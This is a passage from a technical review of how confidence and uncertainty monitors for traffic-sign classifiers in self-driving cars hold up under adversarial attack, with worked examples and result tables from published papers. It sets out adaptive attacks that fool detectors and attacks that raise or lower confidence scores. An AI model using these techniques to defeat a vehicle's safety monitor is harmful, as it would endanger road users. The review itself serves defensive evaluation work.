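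Their own addition checks the answer against rules about signs. Separate networks recognise the class, colour and shape. If their outputs break a rule, for example by describing a stop sign that is not a red octagon, the suspicion score rises by a learned weight. The rules alone reached only 86%. Combined with the ensemble, they reduced the false positive rate at 95% detection from 0.86% to 0.54%. A car would have to run the extra networks in full, because the rules did little better than guessing when the three networks shared most of their weights. Foreign signs are a likely weak point, since an unfamiliar warning sign in a red triangle, misread as a German warning sign, would satisfy every rule.

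*HALO* (2025) compares training methods on GTSRB, with photographs of textures as the unknown images. AUROC ranged from 91.5% to 99.75% on unperturbed images, but perturbing the images changes the ranking of the methods considerably. The paper presents the textures as a stand-in for conditions such as fog over road markings, but a foggy sign is much harder to distinguish from a clear sign than a texture is.

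Neither test includes foreign signs or measures whether a score detects misread signs in bad weather. High figures against scenes and textures are weak evidence of how well a score would handle the harder case of a Belgian sign that looks almost German. The low LAAS figures for Belgian signs are not reliable evidence either, because of the shared classes and the thresholds.

Models pretrained on very large and varied image collections can also monitor inputs from outside the classifier. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the image encoders of four such models, including CLIP and DINOv2. An encoder turns each of a driving system's training images into a list of features, and a statistical model learns which features are common. At run time, the monitor rejects an image whose features are improbable under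 that model. The monitor doesn't need the classifier's weights or scores, so a carmaker that receives only class labels could use it.

Keser and colleagues trained the monitor on street scenes from German and neighbouring cities and tested it on fog, unexpected objects on the road and combinations of changes. The pretrained features detected these better than the established methods did. Rejecting the most unusual images also improved the results of a separate network that labels every pixel of the scene, so the monitor caught some images that were likely to cause errors. However, they scored whole scenes, and a small unfamiliar sign at the roadside may hardly change the features of the full image. A carmaker could run the encoder on each cropped sign instead, but every sign would then need its own pass through a large model.

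## Attacks aimed at the predicted class

The formulas for FGSM and PGD do not contain the confidence score, but an attack that shifts the logits shifts the softmax score too. A strong attack can produce a wrong answer with higher confidence than a weak attack does, so a detector that works at one perturbation budget may fail at a larger one.

### Confidence falls and then recovers

Take a classifier with only two classes, "stop" and "yield", and a photograph of a stop sign. Let $g$ be the logit for "stop" minus the logit for "yield". The softmax probability of "stop" is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the confidence in whichever class wins is

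$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|g|}}$$

The sign of the gap $g$ determines the predicted class, but the confidence depends only on $|g|$. The table shows an attack that moves $g$ from 5 to −5.

| Gap $g$ | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Stop | 0.993 |
| 3 | Stop | 0.953 |
| 1 | Stop | 0.731 |
| 0 | Tie | 0.500 |
| −1 | Yield | 0.731 |
| −3 | Yield | 0.953 |
| −5 | Yield | 0.993 |

A monitor that requires a confidence of 0.9 rejects every image with a gap between −2.2 and 2.2. It rejects the misread sign when the gap is −1 but accepts it at −3. It also rejects the correct reading at a gap of 1, so an attack too weak to change the classifier's answer can still leave the car without a reading.

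Real images start with different gaps. Suppose four stop signs have gaps of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and an attack lowers all four by the same amount. The same monitor then gives these results:

| Gap lowered by | Resulting gaps | Wrong answers | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1, 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | −5, −3, −1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
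| 13 | −9, −7, −5, −3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A tester would report a detection rate of 100% after trying only the weakest attack and 0% after trying only the strongest. Real attacks don't lower every gap equally, and the gap need not fall in proportion to $\varepsilon$. With 43 classes, the confidence can also fall below 50% when several classes nearly tie, but it rises again in the same way if the attack continues after the predicted class has changed.

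PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead after the prediction changes, because the loss it maximises continues to grow. In the two-class example, the loss is 0.69 at the tie and 5.01 at a gap of −5. Other attacks can stop earlier. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that a tester can stop BIM, a close relative of PGD, at the first step that produces a wrong class, or let it continue. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for this, $\kappa$. Once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$, a larger lead no longer improves the attack's objective. With two classes, the wrong answers have a confidence of about 50% at $\kappa = 0$ and 99.3% at $\kappa = 5$.

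This probably explains much of why the softmax score worked well against the Carlini-Wagner attack but not against PGD in Capelli and colleagues' tests on general photographs. Readers can learn little about a softmax threshold from its detection rate against the Carlini-Wagner attack unless the paper also gives $\kappa$.

### Dropout variance as an attack detector

Feinman and colleagues wanted a detector that did not depend on which attack had produced the image. They assumed that a perturbed image lies outside the region of feature space that natural images occupy, and considered three cases. The image could be far from the training images of the wrong class, close to them and near the boundary between the two classes, or close to them but far from the boundary.

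A density estimate covers the first possibility. For an image $x$ with predicted class $t$, it adds up the similarity between the image's last-layer features $\phi(x)$ and those of every training image $x_i$ in that class:

$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A low value means the image resembles few training images of the predicted class. For images near the boundary, Feinman and colleagues used the variance over 50 Monte Carlo dropout passes. The third possibility is the difficult one for both measures.

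A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combined the two measures. The combination had an AUC of 92.6% on handwritten digits and between 85% and 93% across several datasets, including CIFAR-10. The images that the detector was supposed to accept included some with random noise, which makes the test harder and more useful because a detector that merely noticed noise would have raised many false alarms.

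The 2019 survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives the intuition behind the dropout part, that uncertainty should be large for adversarial inputs. This holds near the boundary. Suppose dropout raises the gap in the two-class example by 2 in half the passes and lowers it by 2 in the other half. At a gap of 0, the probability of "stop" alternates between 88% and 12%, with a variance of 0.145. At −5, it alternates between 4.7% and 0.1%, with a variance of 0.0005, the same as at +5, where the unattacked image started. As the attack gets stronger, dropout variance rises and then falls back to its clean value, while the softmax score does the opposite.

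The density estimate can also recover as an attack continues. In a small experiment with BIM on handwritten digits, Feinman and colleagues plotted the density after each step. The estimate for the true class fell while the estimate for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. They expected the image to approach the wrong class without quite reaching it. An attacker who knows about the density estimate has a particular reason to push the image further, which a standard attack lacks.

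The detector also works only on networks with dropout layers. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), another survey, considers this a drastic restriction because batch normalisation, a newer training technique, had given better results than dropout.

### The case for adaptive testing

Defensive distillation trains a network on the softmax outputs of another network. Feinman and colleagues report that it held up well against existing attacks, some of which succeeded less than 1% of the time, until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that succeeded 100% of the time. The earlier low success rates were therefore due to the weakness of the old attacks.

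Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner did the same to detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which examines ten of them, including the dropout and density measures. Dropout variance held up better than most of the detectors against an attack that ignored it. To get past it, they searched for one perturbation that made many random dropout versions of the network all choose the same wrong class, which kept the variance low. This adaptive attack succeeded nearly every time, although it needed larger perturbations than an attack on the classifier alone. For the density measure, they added a term to the attack's objective that penalised low density.

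In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues looked for small changes to an image that give a wrong class high confidence, while explicitly requiring the model's uncertainty to stay about as low as it was on the original image. They computed the attack on a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty has a smooth formula, as a stand-in for a Bayesian neural network. Both the confidence and the uncertainty could look normal when the answer was wrong, so checking the two separately does not guarantee that a monitor will catch the error.

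An adaptive attack on a differentiable detector can use the PGD loop with a different objective:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda\, D(x') \quad \text{with every pixel within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

Here $D$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. The detector flags the image if $\lambda$ is too small, and the classifier may still classify the sign correctly if $\lambda$ is too large. A tester has to try several values because one failed attack may only mean that $\lambda$ was badly chosen.

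A detector that an adaptive attack can bypass may still be useful if it forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation. A perturbation twice as large, for example, may be visible, or too large for a printed sticker to reproduce. Measuring this benefit requires reporting the adaptive attack's success rate as a function of $\varepsilon$, with and without the detector. Detection rates for ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks don't measure it.

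### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training takes a different approach. It runs an attack on the training images as training proceeds, and adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed copies correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Adversarial training makes the predicted class harder to change, but often lowers accuracy on clean images. It does not directly train the network to be less confident when an attack succeeds. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested how adversarially trained networks perform when a monitor can reject their predictions.

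They compared six existing training methods with their own, using small general photographs, two network designs, four ways of varying the training images and three random seeds. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 255-step scale. PGD ran for 20 or 100 steps, and AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, was the main test. The table shows some results for a large network on CIFAR-10, with AUGRC in per cent (lower is better).

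| Training | Test images | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Clean | 85.1% | 86.8% | 2.8 |
| Standard adversarial training | PGD, 20 steps | 54.7% | 77.7% | 15.8 |
| Standard adversarial training | AutoAttack | 51.6% | 97.5% | 12.3 |
| EV-AT | Clean | 88.2% | 85.7% | 2.2 |
| EV-AT | PGD, 20 steps | 59.0% | 79.1% | 13.5 |
| EV-AT | AutoAttack | 55.4% | 97.0% | 10.7 |

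Under PGD with 100 steps, the standard method's AUGRC rose from 3.1 to 15.5 when the training images had a random square masked out. Most of the increase comes from the additional mistakes. The drop in accuracy shown in the table would have raised AUGRC from 1.1 to 10.3 even with a perfect ranking. The rest comes from worse ranking, because PGD leaves more of the wrong answers with higher confidence scores than right ones.

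AutoAttack causes more errors than PGD, but its errors are far easier to reject, which is another reason not to judge a confidence score by whichever attack lowers accuracy most. One possible reason for the difference is that AutoAttack stops closer to the decision boundary on many images. The way the test images were assembled could also matter, because the standard AutoAttack program returns the original image if none of its attacks succeeds. Right answers would then keep their high clean scores, while PGD perturbs every image and lowers the scores of right answers too. If so, the 97.5% figure is optimistic for a car, because a sign altered by an attacker stays altered even when the attack fails.

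Sournac and colleagues found only a weak link between resisting attacks and having a useful confidence score. One recent method, IKL-AT, trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and perturbed copies of an image. Averaged over clean and AutoAttack images, it was more accurate than standard adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85). For three strong existing methods, keeping the risk at 5% under AutoAttack meant accepting only 18% to 26% of images, so a car with such a monitor would run its fallback most of the time while under attack.

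Their own method, evidential adversarial training or EV-AT, uses an evidential network. During training, the attack looks for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the values $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, where $e_k$ is again the evidence for class $k$, and the loss penalises the change:

$$L = L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D(\log \alpha, \log \alpha_{\text{adv}})$$

The first term trains the network on clean images, and $D$ measures the difference between the clean and perturbed outputs. The softmax of the logarithms equals the expected class probabilities, and adding the same constant to all the logarithms changes the total evidence. Limiting changes in the logarithms therefore limits changes in both the probabilities and the total evidence. The rejection score is the entropy of the expected class probabilities.

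Averaged over the four kinds of training images, and over clean and AutoAttack images, EV-AT reached 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.5. The best existing method reached 70.3% and 7.7. Part of EV-AT's gain comes from perturbing the network's weights during training, which some of the other methods also do, rather than from the evidential output. Sournac and colleagues removed this step in only one setting, where AUGRC rose from 6.7 to 8.2, slightly worse than standard adversarial training at 7.9. The special training attack did not clearly help with rejection either, since replacing it with an ordinary attack on the class lowered AUGRC to 6.4.

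EV-AT was not tested against adaptive attacks. Its training attack targets the evidence, but the AutoAttack and PGD images in the test target the predicted class. An attack that searches for a wrong answer with low entropy could well give worse results. Traffic signs would also be a new setting for EV-AT, and Henne and colleagues' trouble with evidential training on GTSRB makes it doubtful that the method would work there.

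### A detector built from several signals

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds an attack detector for cameras and other vision sensors. The detector also tries to identify the kind of attack, using six categories: clean images, FGSM, PGD, patches (strong changes confined to a small area), geometric changes such as rotation, and "functional" changes to texture or context.

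AEGIS has three stages. A network trained on examples of all six categories makes a first guess. The second stage creates ten altered copies of the image, for instance by flipping it, blurring it or masking part of it, and runs each through the classifier. It computes five measures of instability:

- how often the predicted class differs from the original prediction
- how many copies disagree with the majority
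- how similar the early-layer features are across copies
- how similar the middle-layer features are
- the average entropy of the predictions

A small evidential network then turns these five numbers into a category and an uncertainty value.

The tests used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small general photographs in 200 classes. The AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones was 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, 91.0% for patches, 89.4% for functional changes and 88.3% for geometric ones. It was 86.5% for a combination of PGD and geometric changes that had not appeared in training, and 88% to 91% for perturbations computed on other networks.

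None of these tests was adaptive. Boughdiri and colleagues assume an attacker who has the classifier's weights, but they report no attack designed to keep the five measures stable. The unseen combination is new to the detector but does not exploit how it works. Their review of earlier work notes that adaptive attacks can get past confidence-based detectors by keeping confidence high. A similar attack on AEGIS could compute the perturbation over many altered copies at once, much as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout versions. If every copy gives the same wrong class, the first two measures look normal.

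The single AUROC for each attack also doesn't show any change with $\varepsilon$. As published, the algorithm computes the first stage's guess but bases the final category only on the five instability measures, so it is hard to explain why removing the first stage lowered the overall AUROC from 92.1% to 87.5%.

Boughdiri and colleagues describe a possible use in a slow autonomous shuttle that encounters altered signs, and they list real-time use among the method's strengths. But they ran every experiment offline and did not measure how long the detector takes. The original image and its ten copies require 11 passes through the classifier, and the detector also runs two other networks. Flipping would also have to be removed for road signs, as with TriScore.

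False alarms matter more on the road than in this test, where attacked images outnumbered clean ones five to one. The first stage detected 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. If one sign in 1,000 were attacked, which is surely far more than on ordinary roads, 100,000 signs would produce about 90 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones.

### Testing a set of images

A statistical test on a group of images can reveal an attack too subtle to detect in any one of them. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test whether a set of incoming images could come from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. They chose this approach partly because, according to earlier research, detecting individual adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

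USAD combines two measurements of the classifier's features. The first is how widely the features spread within a set of images. The spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images, where identical features have a similarity of 1 and different ones have less. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and incoming ones 0.3, their spreads are 0.4 and 0.7. The test uses the squared difference, 0.09, so it reacts to sets that are too uniform as well as to those that are too varied.

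The second measurement is how each image's features respond to noise. The software adds random noise to an image several times and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features. It then compares the matrices from the incoming set with those from the reference set. Attacked images often lie near a class boundary, so their features should respond differently to noise.

A permutation test sets the threshold by pooling the two sets, splitting them at random many times and recomputing the combined statistic for each split. The test raises an alarm if the value for the real split is in the top 5%. If clean incoming images come from the same distribution as the reference images, the false alarm rate is at most 5% per set for any classifier.

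Zhou and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that modifies PGD to increase the classifier's loss while reducing the statistic that the test uses. The table shows how often each test detected sets made up entirely of attacked CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
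| Spread only | Adaptive | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Noise response only | PGD | 49% | 83% | 100% |
| Noise response only | Adaptive | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| USAD | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | Adaptive | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The spread performs better than the response to noise under ordinary PGD, but the adaptive attack reverses that ranking. Anyone choosing between them from ordinary PGD results alone would pick the spread, which an informed attacker can suppress much more easily. Combining them works better than using either alone, probably because changes that hide the spread don't also hide the response to noise. This is the strongest evidence among the three 2026 papers, although it covers only one form of adaptive attack, and a stronger version might be more effective.

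Attacks are harder to detect when the set also contains clean images. With ordinary PGD and sets of 50 images, USAD detected 90% of the sets with 20 attacked images but only 35% of those with 10. The spread test alone detected 78% of the sets with 10, so the combination is not always better.

A car would have trouble relying on this test alone. Most signs it passes are unaltered, and collecting a set of 20 or 50 different signs may take many minutes. Thirty frames of one approaching sign would fill a set quickly, but they look much more alike than the images in a varied reference set, so the spread test could raise an alarm without an attack. Fog could also trigger an alarm, since the test only checks whether the distribution has changed. An alarm applies to the whole set. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the images by their contribution to it, but the guarantee on false alarms does not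 cover the ranking.

The method is meant for the provider of a model, who has access to its internal features. A supplier that collects sign images from many cars could use it to look for a widespread attack and then examine the suspicious images one by one. However, testing 100 clean sets a day could produce about five false alarms.

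## Attacks aimed at the confidence score

An attacker can make a car mishandle a sign by changing only the classifier's confidence score, leaving the predicted label the same. Raising the score above the threshold makes the car accept a wrong label it would otherwise reject. Lowering the score below the threshold makes the car discard a correct label and run its fallback.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

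In 2023, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, put both attacks into one formula. Let $U$ be the uncertainty that the estimator gives an image, which is high when confidence is low. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \gamma\, U(x+\delta) \quad \text{with every pixel change below } \varepsilon$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives an overconfidence attack, which lets errors through, while $\gamma = -1$ gives an underconfidence attack, which forces the fallback. The formula does not use the true class, so the attacker can shift the confidence score in the same direction on every image without knowing which predictions are correct.

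If the predicted classes stay the same, a carmaker can't detect either attack by checking the classifier's accuracy on a hand-labeled sample of recorded signs. The rejection rate is more informative, because raising or lowering every score changes how many predictions the monitor accepts.

An attacker who treats right and wrong answers differently can get around that too. In the earlier example, monitor A accepted 900 of 1,000 predictions, 18 of them wrong, and rejected the other 52 errors. If an attack raises the confidence scores of those 52 errors above the threshold and pushes 52 correct answers below it, accuracy stays at 93% and coverage at 90%, but selective risk rises from 2.0% to 7.8%. That is higher than the classifier's 7% error rate with no monitor.

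### ACE

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built a selective attack of this kind and called it ACE, for "attack on confidence estimation". If $\kappa(x)$ is the confidence in the predicted class, ACE takes one step like that of FGSM:

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

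ACE then checks the predicted class. If the class has changed, it halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to a fixed number of times, and returns the original image if every attempt changes the class. The classifier's accuracy therefore cannot change.

The two-class example shows why small steps are enough to reverse a confidence ranking. A correctly read stop sign with a logit gap of 3 has a confidence of 95%, and a misread yield sign with a gap of 1 has 73%. Reducing the first gap by 1.5 lowers the stop sign's confidence to 82%, and increasing the second by 1.5 raises the yield sign's to 92%. The misread sign now has the higher confidence, although neither predicted class has changed.

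Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which are general photographs. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for white-box attacks (lower is better). The attack budgets assume pixel values between 0 and 1, so 0.005 is about 1.3 steps on the 255-step scale.

| Estimator | Network | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | ResNet50 | 70 | 269 | 555 |
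| Ensemble of 3 | ResNet50 | 65 | 177 | 533 |
| Ensemble of 5 | ResNet50 | 64 | 155 | 523 |
| Ensemble of 10 | ResNet50 | 63 | 134 | 511 |
| Softmax | MobileNetV2 | 90 | 377 | 625 |
| Dropout entropy, 30 passes | MobileNetV2 | 95 | 343 | 623 |

The single ResNet50 gets 76% of the images right with or without the attack. A random confidence score would give an AURC of about 240 on this scale, and the worst possible order, with every mistake ranked above every correct answer, would give about 582. At the larger budget, ACE comes close to that worst case. Another network, EfficientNet, got almost all of its 20% most confident predictions wrong.

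The smaller budget is about an eighth of one brightness step, so an ordinary 8-bit image file would round the change away. The middle column therefore applies only to an attacker who can alter the pixel values between the camera and the classifier.

In the black-box version, the attacker computes the step on ten other ResNet50 networks and gets only class labels from the target. At a budget of 0.005, this attack raised the AURC to 437 for a single ResNet50 but only to 185 for EfficientNet. Keeping the target's design secret reduces the damage but does not prevent it. For an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks, the AURC was 279 when the attacker used networks of the same design and 182 when the attacker used other designs.

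Attacking a score other than the one the monitor used was often most effective. For dropout on MobileNetV2, attacking the entropy over 30 passes gave an AURC of 588, while attacking the plain softmax score with dropout switched off gave 623. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 for SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output trained to decide which predictions to accept. SelectiveNet with VGG16 had a selective risk of 0.67% at 78% coverage. Attacking its extra output raised this to 7.7%, and attacking its softmax score raised it to 8.3%. Since the network misclassified 6.5% of all images, a selective risk of 8.3% means that it accepted practically every mistake.

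Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the softmax score gives the attacker more direct control over the margin between classes. A tester who attacks only the estimator's own formula could therefore overrate the estimator.

ACE's one practical weakness is that the attacker must know whether each of the classifier's answers is right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model in place of the true labels. An attacker who can see a road sign knows what it means, but would still have to find out which label the car's classifier gives it.

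### Making repeated predictions agree

With dropout and ensembles, disagreement between predictions is a warning sign, so an attacker can try to remove the disagreement. Ledda and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, both using PGD.

The minimum variance attack reduces the variance of the predictions directly. The stabilising attack takes the class $\hat{y}$ that already leads and raises its average probability:

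$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log \bar{p}_{\hat{y}}(x+\delta)$$

In the earlier ensemble example, five members disagreed about an unfamiliar sign and gave "stop" an average probability of 0.60. A minimum variance attack could bring all five to 0.60. That would remove the variance but leave the entropy as high as before, so a monitor that used entropy would still reject the sign. A stabilising attack that raised the average to 0.99 would lower both variance and entropy, because every member would have to give "stop" at least 0.95.

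For DUQ, which scores an image by its distance to the nearest class centroid, the stabilising attack moves the image's features towards that centroid.

Ledda and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They ran 150 PGD steps against dropout networks and ensembles of five networks, and 10 steps against DUQ. In dropout networks, the stabilising attack lowered both variance and entropy more than the minimum variance attack did, which fits Galil and El-Yaniv's finding that an estimator's own formula is not always the best target for an attack. Neither attack reduced accuracy.

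A further test used 600 familiar images from CIFAR-10, which the networks had trained on, and 900 unfamiliar images from the classes of CIFAR-100. The attack perturbed the unfamiliar ones. Without a perturbation, all the estimators tended to reject the unfamiliar images first. As the perturbation budget grew, the ordering worsened until the estimators began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. A monitor that rejects 900 images in the right order keeps the 600 familiar ones, most of them correctly classified. If the order were fully reversed, the monitor would keep 600 unfamiliar images, and every answer it accepted would be wrong.

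Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust method and dropout the most robust. At a budget of 8, the attacks reduced variance to around 0.000001 for ensembles and around 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. A monitor would probably accept predictions with either variance, so the result on mixed images is better evidence for the ranking. DUQ got worse quickly even at small budgets, but larger budgets did not reduce the accuracy of its accepted predictions to zero. Some unfamiliar images were apparently hard to move close to any centroid.

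Ensembles did poorly here, although they had the best curve on clean traffic signs in Henne and colleagues' benchmark. One likely reason is that the attacker can fit the perturbation to the same five networks that the monitor uses. Against dropout, the attacker fitted the perturbation to 30 random versions of the network, but the monitor then drew 100 new ones, so the perturbation had to work on versions the attack had never used. An attacker with more computing time could use more versions, which might reduce dropout's lead.

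Ledda and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of more than five networks might be more robust but would need more computation. Galil and El-Yaniv's results support this at the smaller budget, where going from three networks to ten lowered the AURC under attack from 177 to 134. At the larger budget it fell only from 533 to 511, so extra networks seem mostly to raise the budget an attack needs to succeed.

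Galil and El-Yaniv also found that even an ensemble of three networks held up better than one network. This need not contradict Ledda and colleagues' result, since an ensemble could easily be better than one network and worse than dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network's softmax score, took one gradient step and measured ranking, while Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout and took 150 steps.

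### Tests on traffic signs and road scenes

Neither study used driving images, and the 2023 study ran only overconfidence attacks. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested attacks that raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted class, using the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. Their main attack needs no gradients. It tries random changes to the image and keeps each one that moves the softmax score in the intended direction and leaves the class unchanged.

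| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence, no attack | After underconfidence attack | After overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 98.0% | 59.1% | 99.8% |
| Vision transformer | 94.7% | 92.2% | 49.8% | 97.6% |

On ResNet-50, the underconfidence attack took a median of 103 queries per image. Obadinma and colleagues do not report how many signs a monitor would have rejected, but the mean confidence of 59.1% sets a lower limit. If more than 66% of the images had scored 0.9 or higher, the mean would have been higher than that. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore have rejected at least a third of the signs, nearly all of which the classifier had read correctly.

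Lowering confidence was much easier than raising it. For signs that ResNet-50 scored at about 90%, lowering the score by 10 percentage points took a median of 8 queries, and raising it to about 99% took 63. Much of this difference comes from the softmax formula. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% reduces the logit gap by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% increases it by 2.4.

The overconfidence attack raised the expected calibration error, the paper's main measure, only from 0.019 to 0.029 on ResNet-50, but this measure can't show much of the attack's effect on such an accurate network. The network is wrong on 2.8% of the signs, so if every answer had a score of 100%, the calibration error would be only 0.028, even though a monitor would accept every mistake. A test of overconfidence attacks on an accurate sign classifier therefore has to report results for the wrong answers separately.

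Obadinma and colleagues also tested whether three existing detectors could detect these attacks. On GTSRB, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 95.5% for the standard black-box attack on the class, 83.7% for the underconfidence version and 74.4% for the overconfidence version. The AUC of a detector based on image frequencies fell from 99.1% to 50.4% for the overconfidence version, which is no better than guessing. The 50.4% may be misleading, because the attack stops once the score is above 99% and the median overconfidence attack took a single query, so many of the images had probably changed very little or not at all. When the attacks used PGD, all three detectors had an AUC of at least 88% on both the underconfidence and overconfidence versions.

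The GTSRB test applies these attacks only to the softmax score, not to dropout, DUQ or an ensemble, and it includes no foreign signs. Obadinma and colleagues did attack an ensemble of a ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Perturbations computed on the transformer alone lowered the ensemble's mean confidence from 92% to between 64% and 71%.

There is less evidence from whole road scenes. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) measured the mean and spread of a perception system's confidence in an altered stop sign. With severe sun glare added, the confidence was erratic and never stayed high. An underconfidence attack is meant to produce the same result, but nothing indicates that the alteration was designed to lower the score. Ledda and colleagues used general photographs to attack networks that label every pixel of an image, as many driving systems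 do. The minimum variance attack lowered uncertainty over most of the picture but worked less well at the edges of objects, where the label has to change abruptly.

### Defences

Temperature scaling, the usual fix for a badly calibrated score, does almost nothing here. Obadinma and colleagues combined both directions in the same way as ACE, lowering the confidence of correct answers and raising that of wrong ones, and compared several defences. These are the calibration errors for ResNet-50 on GTSRB after the attack:

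| Defence | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.396 |
| Training on confidence attacks | 0.324 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.160 |
| Compression scaling | 0.097 |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 0.071 |

The two best results are less useful for a monitor than they look. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, moves low scores into a narrow range of high ones. This reduces the calibration error because the classifier is usually right, but it appears to leave the scores in the same order, so a monitor would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A monitor with a fixed threshold would accept more of both. Adversarial Attack Against Attackers alters the output scores to mislead an attacker who searches for a perturbation by querying the model, but an attacker who computes the perturbation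 on a substitute network doesn't rely on those scores.

Adversarial training is more promising because it changes the classifier itself. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained network, an EfficientNet, and saw no significant benefit, although their figures are more favourable at small attack budgets. With a budget of 0.0005, its AURC under white-box attack was 145, against 292 for the ordinary version. At 0.005 it was slightly worse, at 570 against 553.

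Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested 23 networks trained to resist much larger perturbations. They attacked each image to lower and then to raise the entropy, and measured the distance between the lowest and highest values they could reach. For CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the average distance ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, on a scale where ten equally likely classes give 2.30. This range excludes one network with a lower average, because its gradients are unreliable and the attack may have failed. Among the rest, the network with the largest average distance kept 64% accuracy under attacks on the predicted class, while the one with the smallest kept only 52%, so resistance to misclassification is a poor guide to how stable the score is.

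Their explanation comes from a two-class model. Suppose the correct probability of a class is $z$, and an attack can shift the network's output by $\beta$. Adversarial training then settles at

$$p = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network outputs 77%. An overconfidence attack then has to raise the output by a larger amount, and an underconfidence attack has to overcome the network's training to keep images away from the class boundary. The model assumes unlimited data and a training process that reaches equilibrium.

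Low scores offer only weak protection, though. One CIFAR-10 network's scores were on average 39 percentage points too low without an attack and still 29 points too low after an overconfidence attack. A carmaker using this network would have to lower the threshold to get a usable number of readings, and the attacker would then need to raise the scores by less. An image can also be rejected even if it stays on the correct side of the class boundary.

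The same study used an attack on unfamiliar images that *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) had introduced. The attacker perturbs an image of an unknown class to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 familiar CIFAR-10 images with 800 unfamiliar ones, which were either CIFAR-100 images from similar classes or handwritten digits. The table gives the AUROC for using entropy to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, for three of the adversarially trained networks.

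| Network | Similar classes, no attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Digits, no attack | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal2021 (70-16) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Wang2023 (70-16) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Xu2023 (28-10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The first two networks still rank most pairs correctly, which is better than the reversal the 2023 study found in ordinary networks. The third has the best results without an attack but does worse than chance on similar classes at the full attack budget. In all three, the attack did more damage on similar classes than on digits, and a foreign road sign is closer to the similar classes. The attack did not alter the familiar images, so an attacker who also lowered their confidence would probably reduce these figures further.

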